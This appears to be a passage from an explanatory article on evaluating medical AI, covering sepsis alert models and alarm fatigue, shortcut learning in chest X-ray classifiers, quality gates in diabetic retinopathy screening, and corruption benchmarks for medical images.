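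Tuttle and colleagues calculated the model's performance per visit and per hour from the same data. For the per-visit result, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients without sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each correct one. For the per-hour result, they checked, for every hour of every stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one.

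Tuttle and colleagues consider the per-visit figure too optimistic. It excludes false alerts for patients with sepsis more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to flag them wrongly.

The other two teams also tested individual predictions and got higher AUROCs of 0.84 over eight hours at Mass General Brigham and 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours at the four health systems. Their models were trained locally. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged the results hour by hour, so their AUROC probably gained little from sepsis being most common soon after arrival. Wong and colleagues found that, even with the higher AUROCs, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Many of those alerts would be for the same few patients, because the model recalculates each score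 every 15 minutes.

### Alarm fatigue

Like bedside monitors, sepsis alerts can cause alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or stop responding. Abdelqader and colleagues describe a nurse paged at 2 a.m. about a patient who seems well and has already set off three sepsis alerts that shift. False alarms take up nursing time and can lead to needless antibiotics. If the next alert is correct, the nurse may dismiss it, and the hospital then misses a case that the model detected.

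Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a precision of about 60% reasonably balances useful warnings against alarm fatigue. The new model's precision is far below that. At Mass General Brigham, it never passed 50%, even at thresholds that very few patients reached.

Michigan switched off the original model's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives two possible reasons. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, which may have made the model less accurate, and even accurate alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed hospital.

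Hospitals can also mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, though the remaining ones were no more accurate. In the Tufts data, the same mute lowered the AUROC per prediction from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who develop sepsis often set off an alert too early, and the mute then blocks a later, well-timed alert. This drop may exaggerate the harm, since a doctor who examined the patient after the early alert might still be watching them closely.

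Alert counts alone do not show how staff react. Wong and colleagues did not report how often staff dismissed the new model's alerts, and staff at Mass General Brigham and Tufts saw no alerts. Better figures exist for a different system, Johns Hopkins University's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) found that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Staff can therefore keep evaluating a system's alerts even when they reject most of them.

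### Do the warnings save lives?

A companion paper, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022), examined deaths among patients monitored by TREWS. It covered 590,736 patients at the five hospitals and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. These patients were less likely to die in hospital when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. After adjustment for how ill they were, the difference was 3.3 percentage points, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

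This comparison is stronger evidence than an AUROC because it uses real alerts and measures patient outcomes. But clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and they probably confirmed the clearest cases fastest. Patients with puzzling symptoms may be diagnosed late and die more often with or without an alert. A ward with enough staff may also be quicker both to confirm alerts and to treat patients. Statistical adjustment can only remove differences that appear in the records. Every patient in the comparison had TREWS, so the comparison cannot show how many would have died without it. It also leaves out any harm to people whom TREWS flagged wrongly.

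The evidence that the Epic model reduces deaths is weaker. Dutta and colleagues describe a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. The hospital identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are more alert to sepsis may diagnose more of the mild cases. This would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if no more patients survived.

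A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients to standard sepsis care with or without Epic's warning displayed in the record. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* reports that MetroHealth ended the trial early and switched on the warning for every emergency patient. Trials that stop early for good results tend to overestimate the benefit, and this one focused on how quickly patients got antibiotics. MetroHealth also had a team, including pharmacists, ready to act on the warnings, so a hospital that installed only the software might not get the same result.

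## Chest X-ray classifiers that relied on the wrong cues

The original Epic sepsis model could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already ordered tests. Programs that look for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays can similarly rely on a sign of treatment, the chest drain, which is a tube that lets out the trapped air and shows up clearly on the image. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on images without one, which come from the patients who may still need a diagnosis.

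The drain is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Many shortcuts are harder to spot. A letter in the corner of the image, the sharpness of the image or the position of the shoulders can reveal which hospital or machine produced it. If one hospital has far more sick patients than another, a model can guess the diagnosis fairly well from the hospital alone.

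### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reported one of the first tests of whether X-ray classifiers work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

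Researchers trained one neural network on chest X-rays from NIH, one on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and one on both. The table shows each network's AUROC on new patients.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

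The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled test images. Within each hospital, however, it did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. Much of the high pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart.

### How recognising the hospital raises the score

AUROC measures how often a model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. The study's results imply that about 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the others came from NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image would therefore rank most of these pairs correctly.

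- The pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH with probability 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.74. The program ranks these pairs correctly.
- Both images come from the same hospital with probability 0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80 = 0.25. These pairs are ties, which count as half.

The AUROC is therefore about 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86, although the program uses no medical knowledge. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program.

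Their networks could easily have used this shortcut. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was the metal token that staff place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

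To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUROC rose to 0.899 at those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The team changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals, so this is strong evidence that the difference in rates was responsible.

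The comparison between hospitals is less clear. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUROCs are uncertain, and Mount Sinai's labels included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Vallée (2026) reports in *Toward universal representations of the living* that radiology models commonly lose 0.05 to 0.15 AUROC at new sites, and warns that differences in labels and patient mix can contribute to the drop, as well as shortcuts.

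The network trained on the pooled data had the highest AUROC of the three in Indiana, so pooling did not necessarily make it worse. But anyone judging it by its score on the pooled images would have expected it to perform much better than it did there. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, specificity was 71% on the pooled images and 23% in Indiana.

### COVID-19 images from two sources

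Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that many such teams had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly.

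DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical dataset from 408 positive images, mostly cropped from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They built a second dataset entirely from images taken in one region of Spain, though the positive and negative images still came from separate collections made at different times. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from it and 0.76 on the second dataset. Networks trained on the second had an AUROC of 0.995 on held-out images from it and 0.70 on the first. When tested on the other dataset, the networks lost about 47% and 60% of their advantage over chance, respectively.

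DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives a fuller account of the study. The drop appeared in all ten network designs tested, including three that other teams had built for COVID-19. It also remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

To find out which cues the networks used, the team made saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an image affects the score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The team then trained other networks to redraw negative X-rays to look like positive ones, and vice versa. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but many also had different markers and borders.

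Neither method proves that a marker changes the diagnosis, so the team edited images directly. Pasting the marker from a positive image onto a negative one raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. When the positive image was given the negative image's marker, its probability stayed above 98%, so the network must have used other evidence for that patient. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive collection, raised the probability from about 0.001% to 0.8%. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as much effect, and tests on a random sample of images confirmed both results.

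An external test can miss shortcuts that work in both datasets. In both, a larger share of the COVID-19 patients were men, and networks trained to recognise a patient's sex reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 in each. A classifier that used sex as a cue would therefore keep some of its apparent performance on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much the shared cues contributed.

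### Why benchmark accuracy cannot choose between models

Different models can fit the same training data, just as many pairs of numbers satisfy x + y = 10. In the first COVID-19 dataset, a network that relied on the lungs and one that relied on the markers could both score almost perfectly, and testing on held-out images from the same collections could not show which cue a network used.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on a benchmark. Those models may behave very differently on other data. The pneumonia study shows a different problem, because recognising the hospital improved the pooled score, so training favoured it. When training is underspecified, a model without the shortcut might score just as well,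 but arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start of training, can determine which model results.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The models differed only in the random starting values for the final stage of training. Their AUROCs were similar on the standard test of 3,712 images. They varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the smaller sample does not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

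The team repeated the experiment with ten models that classify skin conditions. For one skin type, accuracy varied between models more than chance would predict (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence because the team tested four skin types.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check specific behaviour that the benchmark doesn't measure. A developer can compare a model's results on patients with and without a chest drain, try images from a new camera, or change one detail of an image and see whether the model's answer changes. The developer can then choose, among models with equal benchmark accuracy, the one that does best on these tests. But a stress test only covers the cues that someone thought to include.

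### Shortcuts in medical foundation models

Since those studies, many developers have moved to foundation models. Like the fall detector Mantis, these models are pre-trained, but on large collections of medical images. One family, based on a method called CLIP, learns by matching images with text such as radiologists' reports. More varied training data might make shortcuts less useful.

Recent tests still find models that rely on such cues. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), all but one of the models detected pneumothorax better on images with a chest drain. Pedersen and colleagues attached simple classifiers to 17 points along the image network of one such model, MedCLIP. The final classifier's AUROC was 0.84 with a drain and 0.81 without, a much smaller gap than in the older classifier. Confidence rose in the later layers, which fits a cue confined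 to one part of the image, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

The evidence about MedCLIP is tentative because some of the drain labels were wrong. Another program had assigned the drain labels for the images without pneumothorax, and three of the five images the team checked by eye showed a drain despite the label "no drain". Such errors could hide a larger gap or distort a small one.

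General-purpose models can also rely on signs of treatment. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. One of the main concepts it used was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These indicate that a doctor was already worried about the patient.

The same concern applies to microscope images of tissue. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) cites a study of ten foundation models for such images, which found that every model strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. The models' errors also tended to follow similarities between images from the same centre.

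*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can contain information about the hospital without using it for the diagnosis. The review describes an experiment that filtered hospital information out of one tissue model's output. The AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the disease classifier evidently relied little on the hospital information.

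### Remedies and their limits

Collecting better data has worked best against the COVID-19 shortcuts. DeGrave describes a third dataset, whose positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and period. It had about one-twentieth as many images as the second dataset, yet networks trained on it reached an AUROC of 0.80 on the external test, up from 0.70. Saliency maps still showed some attention to shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a widely shared collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

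When new data are unavailable, developers can rebalance the old. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs using X-rays selected so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases. They then tested the networks on ordinary data and on data with the pattern reversed. They compared several remedies:

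- Rebalancing repeats the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis until they are as common as the others.
- Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to predict the patient's sex from the network's internal values, and adjusts the network to make this harder.
- Feature separation divides the internal values into one set for the disease and one for sex. Training then minimises the classification error plus a penalty for any statistical dependence between the two sets.

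| Method | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Feature separation (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Feature separation (distance correlation) and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Without a remedy, the network did slightly worse than chance when the pattern reversed. Rebalancing recovered most of the lost performance. Adding feature separation barely helped further in this test, but the combination did clearly better than rebalancing alone on eye scans with an artificial cue. All these methods require someone to know the shortcut and label it in every training image. Rebalancing also needs some training images that break the pattern, so that it can repeat them. The first COVID-19 dataset had none, because every positive image came from one collection and every negative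 image from the other.

DeGrave reports that cropping images to the central 75%, which removed the text markers, did not improve external performance. The networks probably switched to other cues, as the pneumonia study suggests, since most regions of an X-ray can reveal the hospital. Randomly altering the training images raised external AUROC from 0.76 to 0.79, but this difference could be due to chance. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues note in *Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025) that finding and correcting shortcuts often requires a lot of labelling by medical experts.

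Causal methods are designed to find relationships that stay the same across hospitals, so that researchers don't have to list every shortcut. This approach relies on the assumption that biology varies less than equipment or working habits. Vallée supports it but finds little direct evidence that models with built-in biological knowledge consistently outperform simpler adjustments, such as recalibrating for a new disease rate.

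*AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which developers reduced medical-image models' reliance on demographic cues such as race and sex. Models that were fair on data like their training data often did not stay fair in new settings.

### When a local cue is real information

A hospital that builds a model only for its own patients might see no reason to remove local cues. Patients X-rayed with a portable machine are often too ill to travel to the radiology department, so they are more likely to have pneumonia. Vallée accepts that such context can be medically informative and that some tasks may need a site-specific model. The review of *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* also warns that forcing a model to ignore the scanner or hospital can remove useful information along with the shortcut.

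Local cues can change without anyone thinking to tell the model's users. Zech and colleagues trained a network to distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so location was a useful clue to the diagnosis. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

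If the hospital bought new scanners for one department, a model that relied on this difference could misjudge the risk for patients whose lungs looked the same as before. Radiologists would have no reason to suspect a fault, because the images would still be clear. Even while the cue still predicts risk, a doctor who already knows which ward the patient is on may count that fact twice, once from the patient's record and once through the model's score.

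A hospital that wants to use a patient's ward as evidence could enter it as a separate input, which staff can see and correct. The network might still identify the scanner from the pixels, so the hospital would also need to retest the network whenever the equipment or image processing changed.

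## Eye screening in clinics with poor photographs

The chest X-ray networks scored every image they received, whatever its quality. Programs that screen for diabetic retinopathy usually check each photograph's quality first and do not grade poor ones. Staff then know that the program has produced no result, but the patient often has to make another trip.

### Why retinopathy suits automated screening

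Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, making them leak or close up. In the most advanced stage, proliferative retinopathy, fragile new vessels grow and can bleed. Fluid can also collect in the macula, the area that provides sharp central vision. Many people notice nothing until the damage is severe. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years, and that laser treatment and injections make this much less likely.

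England began a national screening programme for diabetic retinopathy in 2003. By 2009–10, the disease was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, though better diabetes care may also have helped. The programme relies on up to three trained graders for each patient, and few countries have enough graders. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that Thailand has 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Software that graded photographs on the spot would let a nurse screen patients without waiting for a specialist.

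### From photograph to referral

A nurse or technician photographs the back of each eye through the pupil. Google developed ARDA, a deep-learning model, using more than 130,000 such photographs. The model grades the retinopathy in each photograph as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, and also checks for signs of swelling in the macula. In the Indian programme that Brant and colleagues describe, moderate or worse retinopathy, or macular swelling, leads to a referral.

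Before the disease model's grade counts, another model checks whether the photograph is good enough, a step called a quality gate. *Evaluation of an AI System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019) sets out typical rules for human graders. The photograph must show the whole optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the fine vessels around the centre of the macula must be clear. However, a photograph that shows disease needing a referral counts as gradable however poor it is, because a clear view is needed to rule out disease but one visible patch of damage is enough to refer someone.

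Without a gate, a blurred photograph that hides a bleed can look like a healthy eye, and the program may report no retinopathy. When the gate rejects the photograph, the clinic sees a refusal instead of an unnoticed error. The gate checks the photograph itself, while some other failure detection methods use the model's confidence in its answer. It can still pass a bad photograph or refuse a usable one, and people disagree about which photographs are usable. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, the share of photographs that readers called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%.

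### Eleven clinics in Thailand

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used Google's system. Before the system arrived, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and the results typically came back one or two weeks later. The system could give a result in under ten minutes.

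Google's medical AI rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. A bright room makes the pupil shrink, so less of the camera's flash reaches the retina and parts of the photograph come out dark.

Eye drops that dilate the pupil greatly reduce the number of ungradable photographs. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, which used a handheld camera, 31.0% of 700 patients had at least one ungradable eye before the drops and 11.4% afterwards. But *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports that screening in poorer countries is often done without drops because of restrictive policies.

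Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or paid time off. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and they resented referrals they thought unnecessary. The system graded images on a remote server, so slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours. When the system worked, it sped up screening. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with it.

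We can't tell from the fieldwork how many of the rejections were justified. A nurse who sees no retinopathy in a blurred photograph may be wrong, and the study of reader variability cites evidence that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease of some kind. Cataracts, for example, blur both the patient's sight and the photograph.

### What a stricter gate costs

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have retinopathy that needs a specialist. Of the 1,000 people, 200 have poor photographs, and retinopathy is as common among them as among the rest. The program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% on good photographs, but a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% on poor ones. The gate rejects poor photographs before they reach the program, and the clinic refers everyone whose photograph is rejected.

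Attendance at specialist appointments also matters. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) describes a Tanzanian trial in which 35.9% of people with referable retinopathy saw a specialist within eight weeks of AI-supported screening. The example applies this rate, rounded to 36%, to everyone the clinic refers.

| Share refused | Retinopathy cases sent home | People without retinopathy referred | Referred patients who never attend | Retinopathy cases seen by a specialist |
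|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 54 | 91, including 56 cases | 32 |
| 10% | 8 | 135 | 145, including 59 cases | 33 |
| 20% | 4 | 216 | 200, including 61 cases | 35 |
| 40% | 3 | 387 | 310, including 62 cases | 35 |

Refusing the 200 poor photographs prevents eight missed cases and adds 162 referrals of people without retinopathy, or about 20 for each case. Some of those people would have cataracts or other problems, so not every referral is wasted. Refusing 200 good photographs as well prevents one more missed case and adds 171 referrals.

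Clinics lose far more cases to missed appointments than to grading errors, so a gate that refuses poor photographs can easily do more harm than good. If a clinic refused 20% of photographs and the extra referrals lengthened waiting lists enough to cut attendance from 36% to below 33%, fewer cases would reach a specialist than with no gate.

### Accuracy on gradable photographs only

The same clinic could report very different accuracy figures depending on how it counts refusals. These are the figures for the gate that refuses 20%.

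| How refusals count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 95% | 95% |
| As positive results, since the patient gets a referral | 96% | 76% |
| As failures, since the patient gets no diagnosis | 76% | 76% |

Leaving refusals out measures the grading model but ignores a fifth of the patients. Counting them as positive shows how safe the programme is if everyone attends, with unnecessary referrals lowering specificity. Counting them as failures shows how many people leave the clinic with a correct answer. A stricter gate can raise the figures in the first row while reducing both the number of answers and the specificity calculated with refusals as positive.

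Published results often leave out the photographs that a system rejects. *Evaluation of an AI System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* excluded 652 of its 6,404 patients because their photographs were ungradable or lacked labels. *Deep learning versus human graders* found a sensitivity of 97% for Google's system and 74% for Thailand's graders on 25,326 gradable images. That comparison shows that the system grades good photographs well, but it gives no basis for predicting the rejections in the 11 clinics.

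### Later results from Thailand and India

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked each image as a safeguard, and specificity was about 95% for both. The system therefore performed well in real clinics, but the study excluded people whose eyes the staff could not photograph, and 31.5% of patients were referred for retinopathy, macular swelling, ungradable images or poor vision.

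Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, objected that the wider benefits were "implied but unproven". They doubted that Thailand had enough specialists to treat the extra patients, and noted that nobody had shown that immediate results made people more likely to attend. The Tanzanian trial provides some evidence on this. Only 18.2% of people with referable disease attended after standard screening, about half the rate in the AI group, where almost two-thirds still did not attend within eight weeks.

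The largest deployment with published results is in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where ARDA has screened more than 600,000 people. Brant and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, took a random sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient, and had three US ophthalmologists grade each. Among gradable photographs, sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. ARDA graded four cases too low, but it still graded them "moderate" and so referred those patients too.

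ARDA rejected 947 of the photographs (20.9%), while the ophthalmologists called 596 (13.1%) ungradable, so it rejected at least 351 that they could read. It also rejected more photographs than it graded as moderate or worse (674). Google made the image-quality check strict to protect the accuracy of the disease model, and Brant and colleagues say each institution could adjust it. The clinics took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops only if all of them failed, so some patients whose photographs were rejected may eventually have got a readable one.

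The ophthalmologists found severe or proliferative retinopathy in 146 photographs. Four errors and a sensitivity of 97.0% imply that ARDA graded only about 133 of them and gave no grade for the other 13 or so. If the ungraded photographs count as failures, sensitivity drops to about 88%. If they count as referrals, it rises to 100%. The second figure is the one that matters for safety, provided the patients attend their referrals. The sample also excluded photographs on which the three ophthalmologists could not agree, which were probably among the hardest to grade.

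Photographs of older people are refused more often than those of younger people. Older people more often have cataracts and pupils that open less. ARDA refused 32.5% of photographs of people over 60 and 14.9% of the rest. Human graders have the same difficulty. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* reports that in a US programme with 53,998 patients, 31.8% of those aged 70 or over had ungradable images, compared with 6.8% of those under 50.

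Developers can also train models on the kind of photographs that clinics actually take. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a model built from photographs of dilated eyes. Field workers in India had photographed 11,199 people without dilating drops, and the model's sensitivity on these images was only 72%. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* trained a model on such field photographs and reached a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 96.0%. The improvement in sensitivity is probably smaller than it looks, because the second figure comes only from a benchmark.

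In November 2026, Thailand's health ministry and the drug company Bayer set a target of screening 4 million people with AI, according to the news site Sanook.

### Eight commercial systems on the same photographs

A hospital choosing a system needs a comparison that no vendor controls. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight commercial systems on 201,438 routine screenings from North East London. The vendors had not trained their systems on these photographs and could not see the human grades. The clinics dilated patients' pupils with drops, and human graders found only 5,622 screenings (2.8%) ungradable.

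In the table, a system "flags" a screening if it reports any retinopathy, classifies the images as unreadable or fails to process them. The last column covers the screenings that human graders could not grade. Its figures for OphtAI, Remidio and Retmarker are derived from the study's other results.

| System | Referable disease flagged | No referable disease, but flagged | Ungradable screenings flagged |
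|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 84% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 96% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 60.1% | 77% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 56% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 65% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 51% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 36% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 56% |

All eight systems flagged at least 95.8% of proliferative cases. They differed more on mild retinopathy with damage to the macula, which made up three-quarters of the referable cases. Human graders also often disagree on these cases.

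The last column shows how often each program reported no disease in screenings that human graders could not grade. MONA, which had the fewest false alarms, did so in 64% of them, or almost 3,600, and EyeArt in only 4%. Some of these patients may have been healthy, and a program might detect detail that a person misses, but the study has no diagnoses to check the reports against. NEC's 84% is less impressive than it looks, because NEC also flagged 70% of people without referable disease.

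When Rudnicka and colleagues counted the ungradable screenings as cases a system should flag, MONA's sensitivity fell from 84.2% to 75.2% overall, and to 59.1% among people aged 75 or over. EyeArt's sensitivity fell only from 98.2% to 97.8%.

The eight systems may be better than average, because Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 vendors and the reasons given for withdrawing included doubts about performance on this data. Google did not take part, so the study provides no independent check on ARDA.

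Rudnicka and colleagues recommend using such systems to decide which photographs a human grader needs to see. The eight systems would remove between 26% and 77% of screenings from the graders' queue. A grader would check any photograph that a system refused, and the patient would need another appointment only if the grader could not read it either.

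## Tests on deliberately degraded medical images

Eye clinics have to work with whatever photographs their nurses can take, and diagnostic software rejects many of them. Collecting poor images of every kind, each with a reliable diagnosis, is slow and expensive, so many researchers deliberately degrade good images instead.

### How a corruption benchmark works

A corruption benchmark starts with a clean test set. Software adds noise or blur, changes the brightness or compresses the file, usually at five levels of severity. Each altered image keeps its original label, because adding noise to a picture of a white blood cell, for example, doesn't change the type of cell it shows. Any loss of accuracy must come from the degradation, because the patients and their diseases are the same. The design comes from ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark of everyday photographs.

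In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) degraded images from 12 collections covering nine kinds of medical image. They matched the corruptions to how each kind of image is made. Microscope slides get air bubbles and deposits of stain, skin photographs get the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves, and breast ultrasound gets speckle. Every collection also gets compression and pixelation.

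Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, built a benchmark called MediMeta-C that applies seven corruptions at five severities to five image collections, producing 175 degraded test sets. The corruptions are Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation. Heart ultrasound still lacks a standard benchmark of this kind, according to *Impact of Simulated Artifacts on the Classification Performance of Apical Views*.

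Level 3 blur may be much worse than level 3 noise. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the levels comparable by adjusting each corruption until the image's similarity to the original fell within a set range, from 0.90–0.98 at level 1 down to 0.50–0.59 at level 5. Corruptions with equal similarity can still harm a diagnosis to different degrees. For example, a slight blur can erase the tiny calcium deposits in a mammogram while leaving the rest of the image almost unchanged.

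### Corruption error

Both MedMNIST-C and MediMeta-C compare a model's errors with those of a baseline model. For each type of corruption:

corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5 / sum of the baseline's error rates at severities 1 to 5

A model's corruption error is the sum of its error rates at each severity of a corruption, divided by the same sum for a baseline model. The mean corruption error is the average over all the corruptions. For example, if a model is wrong on 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of images as blur gets worse, and the baseline is wrong on 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, the sums are 150 and 200, so the corruption error for blur is 0.75. Because the score is relative to the baseline, it doesn't show how often the model is wrong. This model is wrong on 30% of images on average, but a model that was wrong on 60% would also score 0.75 if the baseline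 was wrong on 80%.

Di Salvo and colleagues also report a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing, to measure how much the corruption worsens the model's performance. Their table gives both versions for five networks, averaged over the 12 collections. Accuracy is balanced, so each class counts equally, however rare it is.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, degraded | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
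|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (baseline) | 78.7% | 62.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 1.32 | 1.66 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 1.15 | 1.48 |
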